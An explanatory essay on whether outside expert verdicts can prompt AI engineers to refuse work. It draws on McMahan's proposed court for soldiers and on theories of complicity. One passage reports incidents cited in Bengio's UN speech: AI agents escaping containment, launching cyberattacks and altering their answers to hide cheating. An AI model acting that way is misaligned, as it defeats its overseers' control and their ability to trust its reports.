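# Conscientious refusal by AI engineers, and whether outside expert judgment can prompt it

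## What conscientious refusal is, and the question asked about it

Conscientious refusal is declining to do a piece of work because one judges it morally wrong. The work may be a weapon, a permit or a piece of software, and the refusal may be as small as asking for a different assignment. In 2026 the practice became an issue at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create deep learning, the technique behind these models, published an open letter to the companies' researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Bengio argued that neither the United States nor China nor any of the companies is prepared to build AI safely, and that staff who put safety first should leave.

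The question is whether an outside verdict can move the people who do the work to stop. An outside verdict is a published judgment on a particular project by experts who neither work for it nor profit from it. The philosopher Jeff McMahan has proposed a court that would give soldiers such verdicts on wars. Bengio's letter only partly fits the definition. Bengio works for none of the companies, but the letter condemns an industry rather than one project, and it is also a recruiting appeal. In it, he tells readers that LawZero, the Montreal non-profit he founded in 2025, lacks people like them. LawZero aims to build AI that is safe by design. An engineer could treat the recruiting appeal as a reason to discount the verdict.

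### Forms of refusal

An engineer can refuse to do certain work without leaving the firm. The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American professional body, considered an example in *Design of Safe and Lethal Munitions Handling Equipment*. "Engineer Z" worked for a firm with a contract to design equipment for moving and loading live shells, bombs and missiles. According to the project documents, the equipment was meant to reduce accidents among the technicians who handle the munitions and to make the use of munitions in combat faster and more reliable. Engineer Z promised to finish the current job and asked to move afterwards to a team that did no munitions work. The board found the request ethical, but added that Engineer Z would probably have to resign if the firm could not accommodate it.

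Declining the task itself is a stronger step. The board draws on an earlier case in which an engineering intern named Wasser refused to sketch an irrigation system for a resort in a semi-arid region. Wasser cited outside expertise, a hydrogeological study indicating that the planned use would lower the water table. The board held that Wasser could refuse, but thought the intern would serve the client, the firm and the environment better by doing the job and proposing less wasteful designs. Staying to improve the work is the main alternative to refusal in AI companies too. Bengio concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public to do some good.

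Turning down a job offer is the least visible form of refusal, since the company may never learn why the candidate went elsewhere. Resignation is more visible, but people resign in very different ways. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Benton had planned to give a fuller account of the decision "at some point", but the resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, prompted Benton to write it at once (Benton, *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, 2026). Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and then left the industry, accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives (BNN Bloomberg, *'They're playing with our lives'*, 2026). A public resignation withdraws the same labour as a quiet one, but it also reaches colleagues, and here it prompted a second statement within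 days.

People can do any of these things together. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Civil Disobedience*, when many people object on grounds of conscience, their combined impact can come close to that of a public protest, even if each of them only wanted to avoid taking part in something wrong.

### Civil disobedience, whistleblowing and strikes

The political philosopher John Rawls used the term in an older, narrower sense, to mean not complying with a legal command or official order that applies to a person more or less directly. *Conscientious refusal* (2015), an entry in a reference work on Rawls, contrasts this with civil disobedience. A conscript who refuses to serve fits Rawls's definition, but most engineers who decline an instruction do not, because the instruction comes from an employer and the law usually leaves them free to quit. The wider sense keeps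 Rawls's idea of acting on conscience but does not require a legal order.

Civil disobedience, by contrast, requires breaking a law. Rawls, in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, described it as a public, nonviolent, conscientious and political act contrary to law, usually aimed at changing the law or government policy. The protester appeals to the majority's sense of justice. Philosophers often treat conscientious objection as the private counterpart, in which the objector seeks an exemption rather than reform. Resignations from AI companies do not always fit this distinction. Coxon and Benton broke no law by leaving, yet both spoke publicly and plainly wanted the industry to change.

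Conscientious refusal differs from whistleblowing in that it withdraws labour rather than disclosing information. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a whistleblower as someone who comes across wrongdoing in her organisation in the course of her work and reports it. She may keep doing her job throughout, and a person who refuses may leave without disclosing anything. Philosophers disagree about how to classify whistleblowing. The Stanford entry lists leaks and government whistleblowing under "uncivil disobedience", while the chapter *Charting Dissent* treats political whistleblowing as a distinctive form of *civil* dissent against government secrecy and denies that it is conscientious objection. The difference between whistleblowing and refusal also matters morally. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, observes that people often think whistleblowing needs a justification.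 An engineer who asks for other work and keeps the employer's confidences has much less to justify.

Workers striking over pay don't object to the work itself, so more money would bring them back, but it would not bring back a sincere conscientious refuser. Engineers who refuse as a group can still use the striker's leverage, withholding their labor, for a different end. Erhardt Graeff, who teaches at Olin College, an American engineering school, links engineers' refusals to peasants who would not till the fields and factory workers who stayed away until they were treated better, in the college's *The Art of Saying "No"* (2021).

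### Unjust projects and unsafe projects

A verdict that a project is unjust means that its aim or use wrongs people, while a verdict that it is unsafe means that it imposes an unacceptable risk, however good the aim. The two can differ sharply, as they do for Engineer Z's loading equipment, which had safety interlocks that protected the technicians but also made the weapons more effective. A better interlock might fully satisfy someone who objects only to the danger of accidental detonation, but it would not address an objection to the killing.

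Much of the evidence for an "unjust" verdict is available while the work is going on, including who the customer is, what the contract requires, and what the product is for. People who agree on these facts may still disagree about whether the aim is wrong, but their disagreement is mostly moral. The verdict still involves some forecasting, since a tool sold for one use may end up in another, and anyone judging a weapons project has to guess at the wars in which armies will use the weapons.

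An "unsafe" verdict depends much more heavily on forecasts. Whoever issues it must estimate how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and whether safeguards will arrive in time, then decide how much risk is too much. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, published on 23 September 2026, began its case with incidents already on record: AI agents had escaped their containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating. The step from these incidents to a catastrophe is a prediction, and Benton's essay words it as one: within a couple of years there *may* be AI agents smarter than any human, and humanity *may* not survive the transition. Two engineers could accept every reported incident and still disagree about that prediction.

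Bengio's letter states that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable. By that standard, nobody has to settle whether the probability is one in ten or one in a thousand. Taken literally, though, it would rule out any advanced AI research with a risk above zero, and LawZero would have to show that its own work meets it. Most people who use the word "unsafe" have some threshold in mind, so how likely a catastrophe is still matters.

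The two verdicts also give an engineer different reasons to leave. A careful engineer who stays on an unsafe project may make it safer, and better safeguards could eventually make the verdict outdated, but if the project's aim is unjust, careful work may only help it succeed.

### The chain from verdict to effect

For an outside verdict to change a project by way of the people who build it, five things have to happen:

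1. Experts issue a verdict on the project.
2. An engineer on the project hears the verdict and believes it.
3. The engineer thinks it bears on his or her own conduct.
4. The engineer accepts the cost of refusing.
5. The refusal affects the project.

Graeff's students at Olin went through most of these steps on a small scale. In autumn 2019 a student team was consulting for a charity that works against human trafficking. The charity wanted software to collect advertisements from escort sites automatically and pick out possible victims. Graeff, the team's adviser, pointed out that the tool could also gather data on voluntary sex workers without their consent and pass it to the police. The students then consulted an expert on technology and trafficking, who described how police treat both groups and noted that the charity had no survivors among its representatives. After several discussions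 with the charity about making the tool less harmful, the team refused to build it. The expert's judgment clearly influenced the decision, but the students had asked for it, and their own adviser had raised the first doubt. They also had no salaries to lose. As for the fifth step, the charity had been collecting the advertisements by hand for over a year and remained free to look for another builder.

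A break at any point stops the process, and there are examples at each. The NSPE board never gave Engineer Z a verdict. It affirmed a right to follow one's conscience but expressly declined to rule on the ethics of war. People can also fail to believe warnings, even forceful ones from peers. Bengio recalls playing down colleagues' arguments for years, through what the letter calls motivated reasoning, and says he changed his mind when ChatGPT was released. This is one man's recollection, but it counts against putting much faith in verdicts, because a product release persuaded him after expert arguments had not.

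The third step is easy to overlook because it seems to follow from the second. In remarks quoted in Bengio's letter, Coxon described Anthropic colleagues who saw a decent chance of AI development spiralling out of control but kept working, reasoning that the race would go on regardless and that the best they could do was make their own part as safe as possible. They already accepted the danger, but they seem to have lacked a norm of implication, a shared understanding in a group that whoever contributes to a project is implicated in what it does and must answer for it. Without that norm, an engineer can fully accept a verdict and still treat it as being only about the company.

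The personal consequences can stop someone who has come that far. The NSPE board, while upholding Wasser's right to refuse, warned that refusing could create significant career problems. A refusal can also fail to prevent what the engineer objects to. In NSPE's *Public Welfare*, a government engineer asked the state registration board about a permit and learned that he could lose his licence if he prepared one that broke environmental rules. He refused to issue it, but his department authorised it anyway. The case attracted press coverage and a state investigation, so his refusal may have had later effects.

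Because the steps come in sequence, moderate doubts about each add up to a large doubt about the whole. To illustrate with hypothetical figures, if each of the five steps had an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, all five would succeed about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Unlike the others, the last step depends on how many people refuse and on their replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work in their place. People who refuse because of what they have seen themselves don't need an outside verdict, but they still face the personal consequences of refusing and the question of whether it will have any effect.

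### Who works at frontier AI companies

The people whose refusal is in question are few relative to their companies' revenue. Mentat's news digest *The first frontier lab files* reports that Anthropic had roughly 5,000 staff in mid-2026, and that Google had about 32,000 when it reached a similar revenue. Not all staff at AI companies train models. OpenAI's British subsidiary, for example, does both commercial work and research. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, which tracks public job listings, counted 749 openings at OpenAI across 33 teams in August 2026, including posts in data collection, security, power management and alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

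AI companies pay their employees very well. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) draws on the subsidiary's accounts, which show an average of 110 employees, an average salary of about £794,000, and a total staff cost of £258 million. Nearly two-thirds of that total, £168 million, was share-based compensation, which ties employees' wealth to the company's success. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) reports that Anthropic's wage bill had passed $100,000 per employee per month by November 2026, or more than $1.2 million a year. A few very large awards may lift these averages well above what a typical engineer receives.

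Companies pay this much because they compete for a small pool of people. Experience training the largest models is hard to get outside the few firms that train them, and those firms hire from one another, as Coxon's move from OpenAI to Anthropic illustrates. Money alone does not solve the shortage. LawZero had just secured more than $200 million from the Canadian and German governments when Bengio said it lacked people and time. On FirstIn's list, OpenAI's opening for a researcher in robustness and safety training had been listed for 3.2 years, and one for an alignment researcher for two years. These figures may overstate the shortage, because a company can leave one listing up and hire many people through it.

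These workers are scarce, which gives them bargaining power that most employees never have, but that power may not last. Benton writes that the companies are racing to build AI systems that can improve themselves. The more they succeed, the fewer workers they will need who might refuse.

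## The proposal for an independent court to guide soldiers

The most developed argument that an outside verdict could lead people to refuse to take part is about soldiers rather than engineers. In *The Prevention of Unjust Wars*, McMahan (2013) proposed a court of experts that would judge wars while they were going on and publish its verdicts for the people ordered to fight. The court would have no power over governments or armies. It could prevent a war only if soldiers believed its verdict, thought it was relevant to their own conduct, and refused to fight.

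### Why soldiers fight in unjust wars

In McMahan's account, the people who push for an unjust war are usually a few political leaders who stand to gain power and prestige. They need thousands or millions of other people to fight it, and almost everyone they call on obeys. Soldiers generally think obedience is their duty, and they tend to fear punishment and disgrace more than combat. If they wonder whether the war is justified, they usually take their government's word for it, partly because they assume it knows far more than they do.

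Soldiers who still have doubts can rely on a moral doctrine McMahan calls the Permissibility of Participation. It holds that soldiers do no wrong by fighting in an unjust war, provided they obey the rules of combat. Augustine defended an early version, comparing the soldier to a sword in someone else's hand, and Michael Walzer gave the doctrine its standard modern form in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Under international law, soldiers likewise commit no crime merely by taking part in an illegal war.

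McMahan thinks the doctrine is false. Its defenders often argue that all soldiers threaten others and so lose their right not to be attacked, whichever side they are on. McMahan (2013), in *The Moral Responsibility of Volunteer Soldiers*, replies with the example of a police officer who tries to kill a rampaging murderer because there is no other way to stop him. The officer threatens the murderer, but the murderer has no right to kill the officer in self-defence. By the same reasoning, German soldiers invading Poland in 1939 had no right to kill the Poles who resisted them. Many philosophers now take this criticism seriously, and Lazar (2017), in *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory*, writes that McMahan's school has "radically undermined" Walzer's position.

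The doctrine also discourages soldiers from refusing to fight. A soldier who accepts it believes that he has a duty to obey, that he will suffer if he refuses, and that he will do nothing wrong if he fights. Opponents of the war have no moral argument to offer him, and, as McMahan points out, he would be foolish to refuse on the ground that the war is unjust.

Discrediting the doctrine would achieve little, however, if soldiers went on believing that their own wars were just. In *Can Soldiers Be Expected to Know Whether Their War Is Just?*, McMahan asks why so few soldiers have refused to fight when there have been so many unjust wars. Soldiers might think hard about whether their war is just and reach the wrong answer, or reach the right one and be too frightened to act on it. He doubts that either happens often, and concludes that most soldiers never think seriously about the question.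 His argument against fear as the cause is weak. He says few people would bother with difficult moral reflection unless they expected to act on the result, but people can start thinking about a war before they know what they will conclude or what would happen to them if they acted on it. The proposed court's verdicts could inform soldiers who have not thought about their war, but would do much less for those who already think it unjust and are afraid to refuse.

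### The code and the court

The court would need rules to apply. Just war theory has a traditional list of conditions for going to war, including a just cause, last resort, proportionality and a reasonable hope of success. McMahan thinks nobody has analysed these conditions rigorously. Writers on just cause, for instance, tend to list acceptable aims without explaining what the aims have in common. He wants philosophers to work out a better theory and then turn it into a written code of prohibitions and permissions, simple enough for people to act on. At an Oxford workshop on a draft of the proposal in 2010, one participant advised starting with a definition of aggression, since lawyers already wanted one. McMahan replied that he wanted something more ambitious that could also be used to judge humanitarian interventions.

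Ideally the court would be a court of law, perhaps a special chamber of the International Court of Justice, the main judicial body of the United Nations. That court already gives advisory opinions, which carry weight but are not binding. But international courts depend on the consent of states, and McMahan sees no prospect that governments will consent to a body that could declare their wars illegal. The United States, Russia, China and India had all declined to ratify the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes.

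McMahan proposes an unofficial court. A congress of international lawyers, moral philosophers, retired military lawyers, and judges and prosecutors from the tribunals for Rwanda and Yugoslavia would draft the code, design the court and decide how to appoint its judges. Nobody would have to obey the court, but it would have epistemic authority if people had good reason to believe its judgments. McMahan thinks the consent of states would be a handicap for such a court, because leaders accept restrictions that serve their interests. A code written to win their agreement would reflect a bargain between states rather than the morality of war.

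The court would borrow many of its procedures from criminal courts. The judges would apply a published code, take submissions from both sides and from outsiders, follow rules of evidence, and publicly explain their decisions. They would come from different countries and religious backgrounds, and would recuse themselves from any case involving a state to which they had close ties, such as citizenship. A staff of regional specialists would follow events for them.

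Unusually for a court, it would open its own cases, because it could not wait for a government or a UN agency to ask. It would rule as early in a war as it could, or before the fighting began if the build-up was long. It would also have to monitor each war and revise its verdict when the facts changed. A just war becomes unjust if an army achieves its just aim and then fights on for something else. McMahan thinks the reverse arguably happened in Iraq, where the invasion may have been unjust but the collapse of all political authority may have justified the occupation that followed.

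A war can also have both just and unjust parts. McMahan imagines soldiers whose only task is to free political prisoners, in a war whose main aim is to seize oilfields. A single verdict on the whole war could mislead them. At the workshop McMahan suggested that the court might judge particular aims or missions instead, though he admitted he had not worked this out.

The court would not punish anyone. Most soldiers in unjust wars act in ignorance and under threat, so McMahan thinks they deserve little or no punishment. There would be too many of them to try fairly, and no state would hand over tens of thousands of its citizens for obeying its own orders. A court that only gave guidance would also avoid the risk of punishing innocent people because of a mistaken verdict.

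### How the court would earn trust

A new court would have no reputation, but McMahan expects it to build one by issuing verdicts that later opinion confirms. Americans argued bitterly about the Vietnam War at the time, but he says there is now general agreement that it was unjust. If the court's verdicts regularly matched the consensus that forms once passions have cooled, and if people came to find its reasons convincing, soldiers would have grounds to trust it in new cases. A workshop participant offered Amnesty International as a precedent. Nobody had asked for its opinion on human rights abuses, but it was so careful that governments and the public came to take its reports seriously.

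Building a reputation this way would be slow. Major wars are fairly rare and a consensus about one may take decades to form, so soldiers in the first several wars would have little track record by which to judge the court. Later opinion can also be wrong, and an influential court would help shape the consensus used to judge it.

McMahan would also have soldiers look at how the judges voted, because they could be highly confident in a unanimous verdict but much less so in one decided by a single vote. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose nine judges vote independently, each has a 70% chance of being right, and the war was equally likely beforehand to be just or unjust. The odds that a unanimous verdict is right are then about 2,000 to 1 ((0.7/0.3)^9 ≈ 2,050). A 5–4 verdict has only a 70% chance of being right, which is no better than asking one judge. Real judges would read the same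 evidence and might share the same training, so they could all make the same mistake, and unanimity would then be much weaker evidence.

McMahan thinks a close vote would still be useful to soldiers, because they would learn from it that the question was hard. Soldiers on both sides might reasonably conclude that, given the evidence they had, they were permitted to go on fighting.

### What a verdict could change

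McMahan doubts that arguments about justice will restrain leaders who want a war, so he expects the court to mainly influence the consciences of soldiers and citizens. He writes that many soldiers might refuse to fight because of a verdict, "particularly" where their culture had discredited the Permissibility of Participation. His reasoning supports the stronger claim that soldiers will see a verdict as a reason to refuse only if they accept a norm of implication, the opposite of that doctrine. Soldiers who accept the doctrine could believe a ruling and still see no reason to refuse, because they think their leaders are responsible for the injustice of the war.

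A verdict would also weaken soldiers' excuses for fighting in an unjust war. McMahan holds that a soldier who does so acts wrongly but may have an excuse, whose strength depends on how good his reasons were for thinking the war just and on how much was at stake. The same honest mistake excuses more in a minor war, where the soldier is unlikely to see any fighting, than in one where victory for his side would be a catastrophe. Once a respected court had condemned a war and the news had spread, few soldiers could plead ignorance. The ruling might also bring international pressure on the government to treat objectors leniently, which would make it harder for soldiers to claim that they had no real choice but to fight. McMahan hopes that soldiers who expect to answer for their part, at least to their own consciences, will try harder to find out whether a war is just.

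McMahan thinks that even without a court, a soldier who is unsure whether a war is just should lean towards refusing to fight. It is usually worse to kill innocent people than to fail to save them. Unjust wars are also probably more common than just ones. He assumes that a war can be unjust on both sides but not just on both, so more than half of all sides in wars have fought unjustly. Finally, soldiers are strongly biased towards believing in their own side, so one who comes to doubt it has probably seen good evidence.

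### Objections to the court

Governments have secret information that the court would lack, and they sometimes have good reasons for not releasing it. McMahan replies that everyone who judges a war in progress faces this problem, yet few people conclude that only officials may have an opinion. The court only needs to be more reliable than governments and individuals, and he thinks its freedom from self-interest would usually make up for the information it lacked.

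The respondent at the Oxford workshop was not convinced. He said that British courts have often deferred to Parliament when deciding whether a security threat justifies detention without trial, because Parliament has more of the facts. A court on war might hesitate in the same way, and governments could then present its failure to condemn a war as approval. The published proposal does not remove this danger, since it suggests that the court might limit its verdicts to "unjust" and "not unjust". Another participant wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that soldiers would stay at home unless the court had found the war clearly justified. McMahan said that this would presume guilt rather than innocence, but accepted that it might be the right approach.

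Speed is another difficulty. The court might rule after the damage was done if it took the time to be careful, but rushing would lead to more mistakes, and a government could stall by asking for more time to prepare its case. McMahan accepts that the court would have to compromise between speed and care. He notes that people already hold leaders to account for decisions about war made under time pressure, so they must think leaders can make them responsibly. But leaders have staff and intelligence services in place before a crisis begins, while international courts often take years over a case, as one workshop participant pointed out.

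Some soldiers would pretend to have moral objections to avoid danger. McMahan expects little of this when their own country is under attack, because people who are directly threatened tend to fight. He is more worried about humanitarian interventions, and suggests testing objectors' sincerity and requiring them to do community service or repay some of their wages. He adds that the court would help because a soldier could hardly pretend to think a war unjust after the court had publicly explained why it was just. That reply conflicts with his suggestion that the court might never declare a war just, and a soldier could more easily fake an objection to a war that the court had found only "not unjust".

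The most serious objection is that refusal could weaken armies fighting just wars. McMahan answers that soldiers would refuse far more often when the war really was unjust. An unjust war tends to have features that no government can hide, such as a distant enemy that poses no threat or a civilian population that supports the other side. He also points out that American soldiers must already disobey a "manifestly unlawful" order, even in combat, and that armies have not fallen apart as a result.

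The workshop respondent argued that the court would still weaken democracies more than dictatorships. Democracies teach people to think critically, let them hear what the court says, and punish refusal fairly mildly. Dictatorships do the opposite, and are more likely to start unjust wars. The court could therefore reduce fighting overall and still leave aggressors relatively stronger. McMahan cited Israel, where soldiers refuse certain missions more often than in most armies, yet the country is not considered an easy target. Another participant replied that refusals in Israel had always been too few to affect operations, whereas the court was supposed to produce enough of them to stop a war.

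In his *Foreword* to a book on selective conscientious objection, McMahan calls the possible advantage to aggressors a "disturbing complication". He responds by pointing to the American rule on unlawful orders and arguing that, in fairness, civilians who benefit from soldiers' work should carry some of the risk of respecting soldiers' consciences. This may well be a good reason to accept the disadvantage, but it does not reduce it.

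### The Boston Review exchange

In November 2013 the magazine *Boston Review* published a forum on McMahan's related proposal to give American soldiers a legal way to refuse particular wars. The opening essay ended by calling for guidance on wars from sources independent of the government. Most respondents discussed whether soldiers should judge particular wars at all.

Shannon French, writing in Boston Review, argued that killing in war is an act of the state. She compared soldiers to executioners, who do not retry the prisoner. If the courts have condemned an innocent person, people blame the judges or the jury. French thought soldiers already carried too heavy a burden and that voters should hold leaders to account. McMahan replied in *The Moral Responsibility of Volunteer Soldiers* that calling soldiers responsible for their choices did not make them so, and that a legal way to refuse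 would lighten their burden. The executioner comparison arguably helps his case. Executioners can defer to the court because there has been a trial, with evidence, a defence and rules designed to protect the innocent. Soldiers going to war have had no comparable process, and the proposed court would give them something closer to one.

In his Boston Review response, Charles Dunlap objected that individual soldiers would be overriding a democratic decision and undermining civilian control of the military. McMahan replied by imagining a group of stateless people with no right to kill anyone in a neighbouring country. If they formed a democracy and voted for an unjust war, he argued, the vote could not give them that right. He added that he was defending only the refusal to fight, not a right for soldiers to go to war without civilian approval. Matt Gallagher, another respondent, complained that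 the proposal blamed soldiers for wars while absolving the politicians who start them. McMahan answered that people can act wrongly without deserving blame.

Kimberley Brownlee supported the proposal in Boston Review but thought McMahan had misdescribed it. Brownlee argued that because he wanted officials to assess whether an objector's reasons were plausible, he was really proposing a legal duty to refuse unjust wars, and that a state should not penalise people for doing their duty. McMahan replied that a penalty need not be a punishment, since a parking fine, for example, implies no moral condemnation. Brownlee also thought sincerity was easier to test than McMahan supposed, because sincere objectors tend to declare themselves in advance and try to persuade others. Brownlee recommended helping objectors withstand peer pressure through anonymous channels, ombudspersons and independent bodies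 that would rule on objections.

Brian Imiola argued in Boston Review that soldiers need no special right to do what morality already requires, and that an oath cannot oblige anyone to do wrong. If a dying father makes his son swear to carry out his last wishes, which turn out to include hiring a killer, the son is not bound by his promise. Imiola thought better moral education would change military culture more effectively than a right to refuse, and with less risk of encouraging shirkers. McMahan had also recommended such education, but it would not give a soldier the facts about a particular war.

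Later philosophers have raised problems that the forum mostly did not address. Renzo (2018), in *Political Authority and Unjust Wars*, argues that when a legitimate state acting in good faith orders its members to fight, they acquire some obligation to obey, though other reasons may outweigh it. If he is right, a narrow or doubtful verdict might not be enough to justify refusal. *Epistemic Authority, Sovereignty, and Selective Conscientious Objection* criticises the court directly and recommends giving leaders a say in choosing the judges and placing the court within the International Criminal Court, which it considers fairer to democratic governments and more practical. Those changes might persuade governments to tolerate the court, but they would also let governments help choose the people who judge their wars, and McMahan wanted the court to be as independent of states as possible.

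### From soldiers to engineers

Much of the diagnosis applies to engineers. Executives cannot build an advanced AI system alone, just as a president cannot fight a war alone, although both may eventually need fewer people with consciences, a danger McMahan raises about military robots. Engineers may defer to managers who see more of the company's plans, and they have financial reasons to think well of their work. Many could also hold a civilian version of the Permissibility of Participation, believing that they do nothing wrong if they do their own job carefully and lawfully.

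Unlike soldiers, engineers are not under orders and can usually quit without breaking the law. They may lose a great deal of money, but they do not face military prison, so they have a weaker excuse for staying. They also don't need the legal exemption that McMahan and his critics argued over. But their freedom to leave may make refusal less effective. McMahan expects mass refusal to deter governments by humiliating them and threatening their legitimacy at home, whereas a company can present a resignation as an ordinary career move.

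Several of the arguments for obedience are much weaker in a private company. Dunlap and French appealed to democratic decisions and Renzo to the authority of a legitimate state, but the public doesn't elect an AI company's managers. An engineer working on a government contract is closer to the soldier's position. Fairness to fellow citizens is also less of a concern. According to another response in Boston Review, conscripts who refuse shift a democratic burden onto other citizens, but volunteers do not. Engineers are like the volunteers in this respect because they chose their jobs.

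The harm from an engineer's work is usually less certain and further off than the harm from a soldier's. A soldier may kill someone tomorrow, whereas an engineer's code may contribute to a death years later, after many other people have made their own decisions. McMahan's presumption in favour of refusing therefore applies less strongly to engineers, since it rests partly on the special wrong of killing. His claim that unjust wars outnumber just ones has no equivalent among engineering projects, because it depends on wars having opposing sides that cannot both be in the right.

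On the other hand, the stakes could be far higher. McMahan argues that a mistaken belief excuses less as the stakes rise, so an engineer who wrongly thought a catastrophic project was safe would need very good grounds for that belief to be excused. But he measures the stakes by comparing what might happen if a person takes part with what might happen if that person refuses, so a verdict that a project is dangerous would not by itself refute engineers at AI companies who say that their leaving would put more careless people in charge.

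An outside body would also find it harder to build a track record on AI safety than on war. After a war, people can examine what happened and argue about whether it was just. But if experts give a project a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster and none follows, they may still have been right about the risk. Engineers could therefore learn little about the experts' judgment from a single project, and waiting for a disaster to prove the experts right would defeat the purpose of the warning.

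The worry about democracies and dictatorships has a close parallel in AI. Companies that take safety seriously probably attract more people who would act on a warning, so they could lose more staff than their less careful rivals would after the same verdict.

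## Whether builders share responsibility, and how that belief becomes a norm

An engineer at a large AI company can often truthfully say that the company would have built the same model without her. In *Moral Accountability and Collective Action*, the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz (2010) writes that people cause many of the worst harms of modern life together, and that one member of the group rarely affects whether these harms happen. If people are responsible only for the effects they produce individually, nobody is responsible for the harm. Applied to engineers, this individual view of responsibility supports a civilian version of the Permissibility of Participation.

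### Responsibility for taking part

Kutz's solution is to base responsibility on taking part rather than on making a difference. Pauer-Studer (2018) explains the idea in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* with Kutz's example of a picnic. One person buys the wine and another buys the cheese. Neither purchase is a picnic, but the shared aim of having one explains both, and each person can say "we had a picnic". Each has what Kutz calls a participatory intention, which is an intention to do one's part in something the group is doing. He argues that someone who intentionally takes part in a group's wrongdoing is accountable for it, "independently of the actual difference I make", and calls this the Complicity Principle.

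Kutz applies the principle to the bombing of Dresden in the Second World War. An airman might know that just as many people would have died without him. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, there would still be something morally defective about him if he concluded that he need not care. Unlike someone who stayed home in Iowa, he owes the dead at least regret and some examination of what he did.

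Two of Kutz's examples are closer to AI. In one, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that it uses them in land mines as well as consumer goods. He may dislike the company's aims, but he takes part in them by continuing to work with it. In the other, Miriam, who leans towards pacifism, works in a university laboratory funded by the US Defense Department, on technology that will probably end up in weapons. She says that she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the project that pays for it, and that she makes the excuse because she already senses that she is involved.

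Pauer-Studer objects that some people rationalise so well that they can do Miriam's job without any discomfort, and their responsibility should not depend on how they feel. She would instead ask whether a person's description of the job fits the aims and rules of the organisation that created it. A basketball player can commit a foul and still be a basketball player, but not if he rejects the rules altogether. By this test, a researcher at an AI company who says "my job is to stop us doing anything reckless" is right only if her findings can stop something. If the company always releases on schedule whatever she finds, her description is false, even if she sincerely believes it.

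### Degrees of contribution

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin define complicity more narrowly in *On complicity and compromise* (2017), as a secondary contribution that causes, or could cause, someone else's wrongdoing. People who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, because each of them is a principal. Someone who merely pardons a wrong that is wholly in the past is less than complicit, because the pardon causes nothing. Unlike Kutz, Lepora and Goodin do not require joint action, and contributing knowingly is enough.

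They also measure how much blame a contributor deserves. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their 2013 book, gives the formula as

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

B is how bad the wrong is. R is the contributor's responsibility, which depends on whether she acted voluntarily and whether she knew she was contributing to something wrong. Lepora and Goodin add that ignorance is no excuse if she could and should have found out. C is the size of her contribution, and S is how far she shares the wrongdoers' purpose. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery, but her R is zero, so she is not to blame.

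C, the weight of a contribution, is greater if the contribution is central to the wrong, close to it in the chain of causes and hard to reverse, and if the contributor helped make the plan instead of just following it. Lepora and Goodin call a contribution essential if the wrong would not happen without it in every similar situation. It is potentially essential if the wrong depends on it along some paths but not others, as with a back-up assassin who fires only if the first one misses.

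Suppose an outside panel has correctly found that a company is putting the public at unacceptable risk by building its next model. At that company, a pretraining researcher designs the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns from a vast amount of text. A safety researcher tests the model for dangerous behaviour, and a payroll clerk processes both researchers' pay.

On Kutz's account, all three take part in what the company does, because each job exists to support it. The pretraining researcher is the clearest case. The safety researcher resembles Miriam, except that she took her job to reduce the harm, while Miriam tries to ignore it. But the researcher's tests also help prepare the model for release. The clerk can hardly claim ignorance once the panel's verdict has been in the news, just as soldiers could hardly claim it after a ruling from McMahan's court. The Complicity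 Principle alone does not determine how much responsibility each of them bears.

Lepora and Goodin's formula does. The scores below are invented. B is set at 10, S ranges from 0 to 10, and R and C range from 0 to 1.

| Employee | R | C | S | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining researcher | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 7 |
| Safety researcher | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 2 |
| Payroll clerk | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.05 |

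The safety researcher's score is the most debatable. If the company would never release a model without her tests, her contribution might be close to essential. If her findings delay the release or lead to real repairs, she may be reducing the risk overall. The formula has no negative scores to reflect that reduction, but its result is only a provisional judgment, to be weighed against whatever good she does. Lepora and Goodin developed their ideas with humanitarian work in mind, where an aid agency may have to supply a warlord to feed starving people. They think the agency may be right to do so but should admit that it is contributing to a wrong. A safety researcher could likewise be right to stay even if she is complicit.

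The formula does not multiply S by how bad the wrong is, so enthusiasm for a petty theft adds as much blame as the same enthusiasm for a massacre. This matters little when comparing colleagues on one project, but it would distort comparisons between projects.

### George the chemist

The best-known example of a replaceable worker comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but says the research will continue whether or not George takes the job. If George declines, the job will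 go to a man with no such scruples, who would probably push the research along faster. The older chemist is making the offer partly because this other man alarms him.

Williams thinks a utilitarian, who judges actions by their effects on everyone's happiness, would say George should obviously take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would take longer to develop. This reasoning depends on what Williams calls negative responsibility, the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do.

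A utilitarian who disliked this conclusion might object that George would feel terrible in the job. Williams replies that if taking it is for the best, then by utilitarian standards George's guilt is irrational and should count for little or nothing. George also wouldn't set much of an example by refusing, because he is not a public figure and other chemists have probably made up their minds already.

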